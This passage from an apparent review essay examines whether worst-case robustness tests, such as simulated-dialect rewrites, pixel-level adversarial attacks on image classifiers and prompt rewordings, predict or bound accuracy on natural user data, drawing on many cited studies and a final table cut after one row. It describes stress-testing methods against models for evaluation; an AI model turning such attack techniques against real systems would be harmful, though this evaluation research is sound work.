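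The losses also varied between invented dialects with the same amount of change, especially on classification tasks, so Bafna and colleagues had to average over several dialects to get stable trends. The method is therefore better at predicting a typical loss than at finding a minimum score. It also doesn't model differences in word order or in people's choice among familiar words.

Several studies have tested simulated dialect as training data. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that artificial spelling changes "broadly reproduce the tokenization changes observed in dialectal text", and that further training on such text made models more robust on real dialect tasks in German, Italian and Arabic. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) found that training on simulated dialect speech helped models understand real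 Japanese and German dialects, but made no noticeable difference for Chinese ones. For German, the gain was 0.90 BLEU over adding synthetic standard speech.

Han's results for Korean, with the recent model Qwen3.8-27B, are more precise. Simulated training data gave 63.7% of the improvement from real data on turning dialect sentences into standard Korean, and 91.2% on identifying a speaker's region. The comparison favoured simulated data, which had 26,600 examples against 8,600 real ones. With equal numbers, the share was about the same for turning dialect into standard Korean but fell to 71% for identifying regions.

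The Korean rules produced too little dialect, whereas Ziems and colleagues suspected theirs of producing too much. The Korean rules changed written text only 22–62% as often as real dialect would require, and applying them wherever possible still didn't produce enough dialect, because the list of dialect words was too short. Switching to more conversational source sentences roughly doubled how often Han's rules applied but barely improved results on real dialect. A simulation can therefore contain a realistic amount of dialect and still leave out what affects those results.

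These training results show that simulated and real dialects have something in common that models can learn from. This makes the ranking claim more plausible, since a model that learns to handle simulated dialect tends to improve on real dialect too. The results provide little evidence for or against the bound claim, because training data can be useful even if it leaves out the features that cause the worst failures.

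None of these 2026 studies attacks a model with simulated dialect and compares the score with the model's accuracy on text by real speakers. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, by Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), provides data that would allow such a comparison. Speakers from each of six regions rewrote the same 400 items, for 2,400 in total. Ten models, mostly small and none current, lost an average of 2.8 points. The loss was 6.2 points for one group of central dialects, while scores on northern dialects rose slightly, presumably because they are close to standard Vietnamese. On the hardest group, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points and the small Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4.

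Tran and colleagues chose items rich in words that vary by region, so the losses may be larger than they would be on a random sample. Reviewers judged only 58.4% of the rewrites fully authentic and another 36.6% partly authentic. Text by real speakers is an imperfect standard, though a better one than text from a program.

### Whether users ask the same questions

All the text comparisons above keep the questions fixed, except for the invented dialects and training experiments, which mostly concern translation or other tasks. Keeping the questions fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of wording, but a company needs to know how its system will do on the questions its users ask.

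The mix of questions can matter more than the dialect. Planning tasks make up about 20% of Lin and colleagues' prompts. If they made up half, GPT-4o's success rate would fall from 83% to 81% in standard English, but from 72% to 56% in African American English. The dialect lowers the success rate mainly on planning tasks, so a developer who looked only at the standard English prompts would conclude that the mix doesn't matter.

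Pan and colleagues' results for Chicano English are a less obvious example. The dialect lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU by only about 1 point, although their main table shows a drop of 6.1 points, far more than for any other dialect. The table compares 71.5% on 11,672 questions in standard English with 65.4% on only the 6,772 questions that the Chicano English rules changed. According to counts in the appendix, GPT-4o-mini got 66.5% of those 6,772 right in their original wording, so the other 5 points come from comparing different sets of questions.

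The same thing could happen with real users, and no search over wordings would detect it. Few people type exam questions into a search engine in any dialect, so MMLU is probably a poor guide to what Singaporeans ask. BoolQ's questions come from real searches, but nobody selected them to represent speakers of a particular dialect.

Conversations offer a more natural test. *MD3* (2023) contains several thousand dialogues between English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States, who had to convey specific information to each other. In *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024) gave models conversations from a word-guessing game and asked them to identify the hidden word. According to Tran and colleagues, the models consistently did worse with Indian English than with US English. The players chose their own clues,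 so the gap may reflect differences in what people said as well as how they said it. This is an advantage for predicting performance on real users, but it makes the result hard to compare with an attack that changes only the grammar.

A developer with unlabelled questions from users could at least sort them by topic and compare the proportions with the test set. If 20% of the test questions and 50% of the users' questions were about planning, the deduction for the shift in questions would be at least 30 points, and more if users also ask different questions within each topic. Reweighting the test set to match the users' topics before running the attack would usually be better, because it leaves only the differences within topics to deduct.

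## Whether robustness to attacks predicts accuracy on natural data

Researchers have tested many image classifiers both on photographs altered by an attack and on unaltered, labelled pictures that differ from the training data, a comparison that is missing for dialects. Most of these classifiers are old, but the results can be used to test both the bound claim and the ranking claim directly.

### Pixel changes and natural shifts

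Most of this research uses ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual limit lets an attack change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 4 in either direction. A photograph's variant set contains every image within that limit, and people can hardly tell these images apart.

Natural shifts are much larger, and no one makes them by editing the test photographs. Researchers measure them with separate test sets:

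| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by closely following the procedure for the original test set |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed in people's homes, from varied angles and against varied backgrounds |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the categories |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Real photographs that one older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong |

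### Attacked scores above natural scores

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 classifiers on these sets. They also attacked 19 models that had been through adversarial training, using 1,000 of the original test images. Their strongest attack was AutoAttack, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also use for their standardised benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 19 models:

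| Model | Under attack | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 42.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 17.7 |
| ViT-B | 49.7 | 60.4 | 50.7 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.1 | 53.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 | 9.1 |

Swin-L classified 18% of ObjectNet's pictures correctly. A developer who read its attacked accuracy as a lower bound would have expected at least 62%.

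The other models show the same pattern. For all 19, the attacked accuracy is above the accuracy on ObjectNet and on the sketches, where the bound is therefore false, but below the accuracy on ImageNetV2, where it is true. On ImageNet-R the bound fails for six models, three of them by less than one point. With 1,000 attacked images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points. The gaps for Swin-L (5.0 points) and the smaller Swin-B (3.8) clearly exceed it, while the gap for Swin-S (3.1) is borderline.

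There are two reasons to be cautious about the ObjectNet gap. ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so the two scores cover different mixes of objects. Liu and colleagues' ObjectNet scores also look low. Their ordinary ResNet-50 loses 58 points, whereas *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites a usual fall of 40–45%. But even a fall of that size would leave Swin-L far below 62%. An incomplete search by AutoAttack is also unlikely to explain the gap, because it would have to have missed a failure on 44% of the images.

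The real reason is that no picture in ObjectNet is a slightly altered ImageNet photograph, so coverage is zero and the proof does not guarantee the bound. The proof does not guarantee it for ImageNetV2 either, where the bound holds only because the attack happens to lower accuracy more than a new set of photographs does.

A defender of the bound claim could fairly object that this is the wrong attack. Tan and colleagues wanted attacks that simulate a particular way that real data varies. Dialect rules are at least an attempt at this, whereas tiny pixel changes don't simulate a chair lying on its side. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly criticises the standard attacks for leaving out natural variation in lighting, weather and camera faults. It proposes using models of that variation instead, but notes that there is no known formula for changing the weather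 in an image.

These results don't refute the bound claim for a well-matched simulation. They do show that an attack's coverage can't be ignored just because the attack is harsh. An attack can lower a model's accuracy from about 79% to 62%, but a change of viewpoint and background can lower it by more.

For models with ordinary training, accuracy under attack is usually a lower bound on accuracy on natural data because it is close to zero. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, scored 0% under attack, 71.7% on ObjectNet and 77.5% on ImageNet-A. The 0% is a lower bound on the other two scores, but only because no accuracy can be below zero.

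### Effective robustness

Testing the ranking claim is harder, because a model can do well on shifted data just by being a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy on the shifted data, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both test sets but loses 14 percentage points rather than 5.

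They therefore define *effective robustness* as accuracy on the shifted data beyond what the model's original accuracy predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

The function $\beta$ predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. It comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of 78 ordinary models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

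One of the best models at the time was NoisyStudent, which used 300 million extra images in training. If its original accuracy is $a$, the line predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but it lost only 7.5. Its effective robustness is therefore

$$(a - 7.5) - (a - 8.6) = 1.1 \text{ points}$$

The gain is small for so much data, though it was among the largest that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 for accurate models.

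"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models in 213 conditions to see whether models that are robust to synthetic changes are also robust to natural ones. Effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). For robustness to image corruptions such as blur and fog, the correlation was 0.24. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help.

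The figure of −0.05 comes from a comparison with original accuracy taken out of both sides, so it means only that an attack adds no information about ImageNetV2 beyond the original test score. Attacked accuracy could still rank models well if it rises and falls with original accuracy.

Robustness to attacks does predict accuracy on natural data among Liu and colleagues' 19 adversarially trained models. Their published scores give a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order) between attacked accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet. The same data that refuted the bound therefore support the ranking claim. But ranking the models by their original accuracy, which requires no attack, gives a correlation of 0.99.

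### Rankings across different kinds of training

A developer is more likely to need a ranking when the candidates differ in how they were trained, and here the ranking claim does worse. This table compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three of Liu and colleagues' architectures:

| Architecture | Training | Original | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.9 | 17.9 | 35.4 |
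| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.1 | 9.1 | 40.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Ordinary | 84.3 | 27.1 | 53.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.1 | 17.7 | 59.4 |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 75.8 | 13.2 | 32.8 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 50.7 |

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 11 architectures. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions, for all 11, and raised it on ImageNet-R, which contains pictures in unusual styles, for ten. Ranking the versions by their robustness to the attack therefore gives the right order of accuracy on ImageNet-R but the wrong order on ObjectNet.

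Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely more on shapes and less on textures. A cartoon of a dog keeps the dog's outline but not its fur, so relying on shape helps the model recognise it. This helps less with a chair seen from below, because its outline looks different from that angle.

Synthetic changes that don't come from an attack can have similarly uneven effects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which adds distorted copies of images to the training data. Combined with another such technique, it reached 46.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.2% for pretraining on about ten times as much data. On ImageNet-A, pretraining on the extra data did better, with 11.4% accuracy compared with 3.9%.

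Wang and colleagues' CLIP results are even less favourable. TeCoA and FARE, which each have two versions, make an existing CLIP model robust by training it further against attacks on ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues trained their own model, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start, on a much larger collection of web images.

| Model | Under attack | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
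| CLIP | 0 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| FARE-2 | 17.4 | 85.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| FARE-4 | 35.4 | 80.2 | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| TeCoA-2 | 35.7 | 80.1 | 47.6 | 32.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 42.5 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 60.0 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 |

In the first five rows, accuracy on ImageNet-R falls each time accuracy under attack rises, and the other two columns follow almost the same order. A developer who picked the one with the highest accuracy under attack would get the worst of the five on all three natural test sets.

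ΔCLIP is an exception to this pattern. It has the highest score under attack, beats the other robust models on all three sets, and beats ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit ImageNet during their further training, and that varied data prevented this in ΔCLIP. But ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from resisting attacks.

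(The bound fails in this table too. ΔCLIP's 60.0% is a true lower bound for ObjectNet but not for ImageNet-A, where it scores 46.1%. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that another model got wrong, so it is harder than what most users would upload.)

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that a robust version of CLIP was less accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet-A and on a set of photographs containing misleading text. A newer model, SigLIP2, did better than both in nearly every test, possibly because of its training data.

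One clear success of robust models is in *transfer learning*, where a developer trains an existing model further on a new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that robust models matched or beat ordinary ones across 12 classification tasks, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. They seem to have learned features that are useful for other tasks. But transfer learning requires labelled examples of the new task, which the developer can use to measure accuracy directly instead of predicting it from robustness.

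### Small changes in real images

Robustness to attacks predicts natural accuracy best when the natural changes are small. Taori and colleagues used two test sets of video frames, in which the frames just before and after a chosen frame look much the same to a person. They counted a model as correct only if it classified every one of these neighbouring frames correctly, which gives a worst-case accuracy over a variant set of real images.

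Robustness to attacks correlated more with robustness on these video frames than with robustness to any other natural shift tested. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, so they lost less accuracy between frames than expected from their original accuracy.

However, the adversarially trained versions started from a lower accuracy, and they were still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the worst frames, by 8.5 points in the first set and 0.7 points in the second. Taori and colleagues call this difference *relative robustness*. It is what matters when choosing between two models, because a model with positive effective robustness can still be the less accurate of the two.

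This is some encouragement for attacks on word endings. "He want" is close to "He wants", much as one video frame is close to the next, so robustness to MORPHEUS might predict performance on text that differs from standard English only in its endings. It is less likely to predict performance on text with a different word order or vocabulary.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether resistance to attacks carries over from familiar images to unfamiliar ones. Models with higher accuracy under attack on the original data generally also have higher accuracy under attack on shifted data. That accuracy can still drop a lot when the data shifts. ΔCLIP's falls from 60.0% on ImageNet to 42.9% on ObjectNet. These results are useful if attackers will target the system, but they aren't evidence about accuracy on ordinary users' unaltered pictures.

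### Why resisting attacks can hurt

Moayeri and colleagues offer an explanation for the poor results on ObjectNet. Image classifiers often use the background as a clue, since a pan is usually in a kitchen. They argue that adversarial training can make classifiers rely more on the background, and they prove this in a simple model.

Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ by giving each feature $x_i$ of an image a weight $\theta_i$ and adding up the results. An attacker can change the features by an amount $\delta$ whose size, measured by a norm $p$, is at most $\varepsilon$. The largest squared error the attacker can cause is

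$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \langle x + \delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - \langle x, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. Adversarial training tries to keep it small.

Suppose a model uses only two features, one for the object and one for the background, which usually have the same value. The model could give the object a weight of 1 and ignore the background, or give each a weight of ½. Both choices lead to the same predictions on ordinary images.

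If the attacker's total change is limited in Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), the attacker can move the prediction by $\varepsilon$ under the first choice, but by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71\varepsilon$ under the second, because the change has to be divided between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background. If someone photographs the pan on a bed, half of that model's evidence is wrong.

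The usual limit on pixel changes lets the attacker change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ at once ($p = \infty$), so the prediction can move by $\varepsilon$ under either choice and the background gives no protection. The background does help if its feature has larger values. If they are three times as large, a weight of 1/6 contributes as much to the prediction as ½ did before, and the attacker can move the prediction by only $0.67\varepsilon$.

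Real classifiers broadly fit this account. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image and ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test used objects pasted onto backgrounds from the wrong category. Nine of the ten models trained with the total limit lost more accuracy than ordinary models did, compared with five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit.

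The 20 models also did worse on ObjectNet than their lower original accuracy would explain. On images with added noise or blur, which damage the object and the background equally, they did about as well as their original accuracy predicted. This suggests that the background causes part of the extra drop on ObjectNet, although ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of objects.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial changes can also improve robustness to this kind of shift, depending on how strongly the misleading clue correlates with the answer in the training data and how easy the features are to separate.

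*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared robust classifiers with people and found that a classifier can resist small changes while its category boundaries still differ substantially from ours. It may give the same answer for every tiny alteration of a photograph of a cup, but a different answer when the cup is upside down. The paper concludes that developers have to test agreement with people directly because they can't infer it from robustness scores.

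### Predicting rankings without an attack

Accuracy on the original data is a strong competitor to robustness to attacks as a predictor of accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on original and shifted data for thousands of models. When they plotted one against the other on a transformed scale, the models often lay very close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world.

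Where such a line exists, a developer can rank models by their ordinary test scores. An attack could improve that ranking only slightly and, judging by Taori and colleagues' −0.05, not at all for ImageNetV2. But the line doesn't give a lower bound without target data, because fitting it requires labelled examples of the shifted data for at least some models.

Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data don't always follow a linear relationship. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that detect tumours in tissue slides. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals can't identify the models that fail, but an attack that simulated those differences might. Training on heavily altered copies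 of the slides reduced the variation in scores, which makes this more plausible.

Original accuracy can even rank models in the reverse order of their accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured images of handwritten digits in which the colour was a misleading clue. Once enough of the training labels were wrong, the models with higher original accuracy did worse on the shifted data. Models that memorised the wrong labels caused the reversal, and it went away when training stopped early.

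A recent method also uses only source data but doesn't search for failures. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, measure how much a model's output varies between two photographs in the same category ($SV$) and between two in different categories ($AV$), and calculate

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}$$

If the average squared difference is 0.2 within categories and 0.8 between them, the score is 0.75. A high score means the output depends mostly on what is in the picture and little on how it was taken.

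For 27 ImageNet models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.984 with the ranking by accuracy on ObjectNet. The score still had predictive value after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for original accuracy. On chest X-rays from three outside sources, the correlations were about 0.85. On a fourth source, which tests only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.311, but it rose to 0.663 when they calculated the score for pneumonia alone.

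Mahbub and Biswas didn't include an attack among the methods they compared, but the contrast with STAMP is suggestive. STAMP uses the variation that already exists between real photographs and takes about 12 seconds per model. A text version would need pairs of naturally worded questions with the same meaning, and those pairs would reveal little about a dialect missing from the source data.

### Adversarial questions and adversarial test sets

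There is less evidence for text outside the dialect and code-mixing studies, and most of it comes from people, not programs, trying to fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write either questions that a model would get wrong or questions in the usual way, without a model. They then trained question-answering models on each set.

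Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on varied test sets from other domains. Ranking the models by their scores on adversarial questions would therefore usually have given the wrong order for the other domains. The original evidence on word endings may contain a similar reversal, between two versions of Tan and colleagues' Base-Inflection Encoding.

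The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study wrote new questions, so the adversarial and ordinary sets may differ in topic and difficulty as well as wording. The result is therefore not direct evidence about attacks that reword a fixed set of questions. It is better evidence that success on hard questions doesn't automatically transfer to different ones.

The choice of model used to build an adversarial test set can also distort a ranking. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter easy examples out of test sets. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. In smaller experiments on test sets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

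ImageNet-A is an extreme case, because it consists of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. That is the only reason ResNet-50 came last in Liu and colleagues' tests, with a score of 0.1%. VGG13, an older model that is 6 points less accurate on the original test set, scored 2.2%.

Tests of this kind can also become easy quickly. Taori and colleagues describe a language test called SWAG, whose makers had removed the examples that existing models could easily answer. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later BERT scored 86%, so the examples had been hard for one generation of models rather than hard in general.

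These distortions are another reason to attack each model separately, even though a fixed list of adversarial examples is cheaper to share and reuse.

### When the same question has a different answer

All these tests assume that a picture labelled "chair" would still be labelled "chair" in the new data. In other cases, the correct answer to the same input changes. The answer to "What number do I call for the police?" is 911 in the United States and 999 in Singapore. A model that responds "911" to every rewording of the question has a worst-case accuracy of 100% on an American test set, but 0% accuracy for Singaporeans asking about their own country.

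Researchers call this a $Y|X$ shift because it changes the probability of the answer $Y$ given the input $X$. In an $X$ shift, only the mix of inputs changes. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), most research has focused on $X$ shifts, which dominate in vision and language. $Y|X$ shifts are a particular concern with tabular data, such as records of people's age, occupation and education.

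The paper tests 7,650 pairs of places using three American datasets. One task is to predict people's income. Two people with the same job, schooling and hours may earn very different amounts in different states, so a rule learned in one state can be wrong in another. The paper warns that the source data "may provide little insight on the target distribution".

No search over inputs can simulate this, however many variants it covers or how thorough it is, because an attack changes the question while keeping its correct answer, and here the answer to the same question changes. In the earlier formula such inputs belong to $l$, the share whose correct answer has changed, so if 4% of Singaporeans' questions have a different local answer, the bound falls by up to 4 points. STAMP has the same limitation, and Mahbub and Biswas list this kind of shift among its failures.

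The cause is often a missing variable. The police question, for example, has two answers only because it doesn't mention the country. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that the usual corrections for distribution shift deal only with observable variables. They derive bounds on a language model's worst-case performance that depend on how strong the unobserved variables are. Testers can estimate that strength if they have labelled target data. Otherwise they have to assume it.

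Sometimes the tester can supply the missing variable. The tabular study gives the model extra information about each place, and a developer could likewise add the user's country to every question. "What number do I call for the police in Singapore?" is a different input from the American version, so the two can have different correct answers. An attack could then vary the country as well as the wording, but only if someone had first recorded the correct answer for each country.

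## Worst-case and average-case tests in practice

A company with a worst-case score for its system still has to decide whether the score is good enough, and whether it is the right score to judge the system by. Tan and colleagues propose a procedure for this called DOCTOR, after the initials of its six steps:

1. Define the reliability requirements: what to vary, how to measure performance and what counts as a pass.
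2. Operationalise each dimension of variation, which means turning it into a distribution from which a program can draw altered examples.
3. Construct the tests.
4. Test the system and report the results.
5. Observe the system after its release.
6. Refine the requirements and the tests.

The first step needs linguists, subject experts and representatives of the people the system will affect. They have to choose dimensions concrete enough to simulate, such as "gender pronouns" rather than "gender". Developers, their employers and regulators can each run tests, and regulators should keep theirs secret so that developers can't tune a system to pass them.

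The same algorithm runs both kinds of test, taking either the mean or the lowest score over each example's candidate variants. It also returns the candidates, so engineers can inspect the variants that caused the failures.

Tan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for worst-case performance as a difference from average-case performance. For example, a system that scores 80% on average and 60% in the worst case has a gap of 20 points, and it passes if the requirements allow a gap that large.

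This rule has two weaknesses. A system that gets the same 30% of questions right however people word them has no gap, so the requirements also need a minimum score. The gap also depends on how many candidates the tester draws. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of handling each candidate correctly, independently of the others. Its average-case score is 90% with any number of candidates, but its worst-case score is 59% with five candidates ($0.9^5$) and 12% with twenty ($0.9^{20}$). A threshold therefore means little unless the requirements also fix the number of candidates and the search method.

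### Marking essays in Singapore

To illustrate the first step, Tan and colleagues imagine that Singapore's education ministry sets requirements for software that marks essays. Many students there don't speak English at home, and fluency in the prestigious variety of English correlates with higher socioeconomic status. Software that deducted marks for the wrong reasons could keep poorer students out of the courses they want.

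Which variation should affect the mark depends on what the essay is testing:

| Variation | Marking for content | Marking for grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-standard grammar | No change | Lower mark |
| Misspelt ordinary words | No change | No change |
| Simpler vocabulary | No change | No change |
| Length of the answer | No change | No change |
| Clues to the student's ethnicity or gender | No change | No change |

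"Non-standard" here means different from the variety of English the student is supposed to write. The content marker should also detect answers written to trick the software, and it may need to respond to a misspelt keyword.

Suppose a history answer containing the sentence "The British surrendered because the water supply was failing" deserves 8 out of 10 for content. It still deserves 8 if the student writes "The British surrender because the water supply failing". If the software gives four such variants 8, 8, 7 and 4, the average is 6.75 and the worst mark is 4. A student whose English resembles the last variant loses four marks, and may lose them on every essay. The average does not show this loss, which is a good reason to use a worst-case test here.

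The grammar marker is harder to test because each variant needs a new desired mark. If a tester kept the original mark, they would count a justified deduction as an error. Someone has to decide how many marks to deduct for each mistake before a program can generate the tests.

Tan and colleagues doubt that generated text can fully reflect real language. They ask whether anyone could guarantee in practice that every example generated to test African American English falls within the range of real texts in that dialect, and they leave this problem to future research. Without that guarantee, marking software could fail the ministry's test because of a sentence no student would write.

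### When the average and the worst case disagree

Average-case and worst-case scores can favour different models. Suppose a company tests two models on 100 questions, each in ten wordings:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all ten wordings | 55 questions | 76 questions |
| Right in some wordings | 45 questions (eight wordings each) | 4 questions (five wordings each) |
| Wrong in all ten wordings | 0 questions | 20 questions |
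| Average-case score | 91% | 78% |
| Worst-case score | 55% | 76% |

Model A is the better choice for a search assistant if the wordings are about equally common and a mistake does little harm. Its advantage grows if users notice a wrong answer and try again. With a second wording chosen at random, they get at least one right answer from A on 99% of questions, but from B on only 79%, because rewording rarely helps with the questions B gets wrong.

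Model B is better if someone is trying to make the system fail. For example, if the questions are spam messages and the models are filters, a spammer who can try all ten wordings of each message gets 45 of the 100 past A but only 24 past B.

A company may also serve groups of people who word things differently, and it may not know which wordings each group uses. Model A's accuracy for a group could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, and B's from 76% to 80%. If the company has promised every group at least 70% accuracy, only B is sure to meet that, provided people use no other wordings. If the company knows how often each group uses each wording, it should weight the scores by those frequencies instead, and A might be better for every group.

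### Rewordings of one prompt

For current language models, the variants are often different wordings or formats of a prompt, and testers use "worst" in two senses. Let $s_{if}$ be the score on question $i$ in wording $f$, with $n$ questions. A tester can find the single wording that does worst over the whole test, or the worst wording of each question:

$$W_{\text{one}} = \min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{if} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{each}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_f s_{if}$$

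$W_{\text{each}}$ can't be higher than $W_{\text{one}}$. In the earlier example of four questions with three versions each, the versions score 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, so $W_{\text{one}}$ is 1/2, while $W_{\text{each}}$ is 1/4. A developer who puts every question into one fixed template needs $W_{\text{one}}$. If users word their own questions, the lower bound is $W_{\text{each}}$.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a model's performance varies when only the prompt's formatting changes, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". To save computing time, their search tests the formats that look worst so far on more examples than the others. For LLaMA-2-13B, now long out of date, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 points on one task. The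 median gap across models and tasks was 7.5 points, with only ten formats per task. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

Cao and colleagues tested models on eleven phrasings of each query. Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo averaged 29.18%, but it was 9.38% on the worst phrasing of each query and 54.86% on the best. They couldn't predict the worst phrasing from the probability the model assigned to the text or from the model's internal states.

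Part of a gap like this can be noise. If a model answers each question correctly on 90% of runs, whatever the wording, it will get all eleven phrasings right for only 31% of questions. Testers can check for this by running the same wording eleven times.

Poor scoring can also exaggerate the gap. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring methods mark many correct answers wrong because of how the answers are formatted. With such a method, the older model Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across twelve prompt templates. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the rankings of four open models became much more consistent across templates.

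This is strong evidence against large differences in $W_{\text{one}}$, but not against differences in $W_{\text{each}}$. People also checked the answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Choosing the best template for each question would therefore give a score 27 points higher than choosing the worst, even if all the templates have about the same overall accuracy.

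### Recent models

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as passed only if a model succeeds on all ten related prompts. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, scored 95.9% on the original prompts and about 78% on this stricter measure. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th place on the first measure to 7th on the second.

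The drop for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks. If it had failed each prompt 4.1% of the time, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten for only 66% of tasks. Some of the prompts also change the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", so the 78% is not quite a worst-case score over rewordings.

Romanou and colleagues compared several kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change to individual words, such as a typing error or extra spaces, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning). The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Both models have since been superseded. The paraphrases may have been easy partly because a language model wrote them, which can make the wording more standard. If so, testing only with machine-written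 paraphrases would overestimate the worst-case score for real users.

A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, and for some changes the new ranking was very close to the old one.

The clearest disagreement between average and worst scores comes from an October 2026 study of a simple task. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer 100 questions in an exact number of words, and gave this instruction in six ways. A program counted the words, so the models couldn't lose marks for phrasing a correct answer unexpectedly. The table gives the results for five models, with means calculated from the published scores:

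| Model | Best wording | Mean | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 62.9 | 24.0 |
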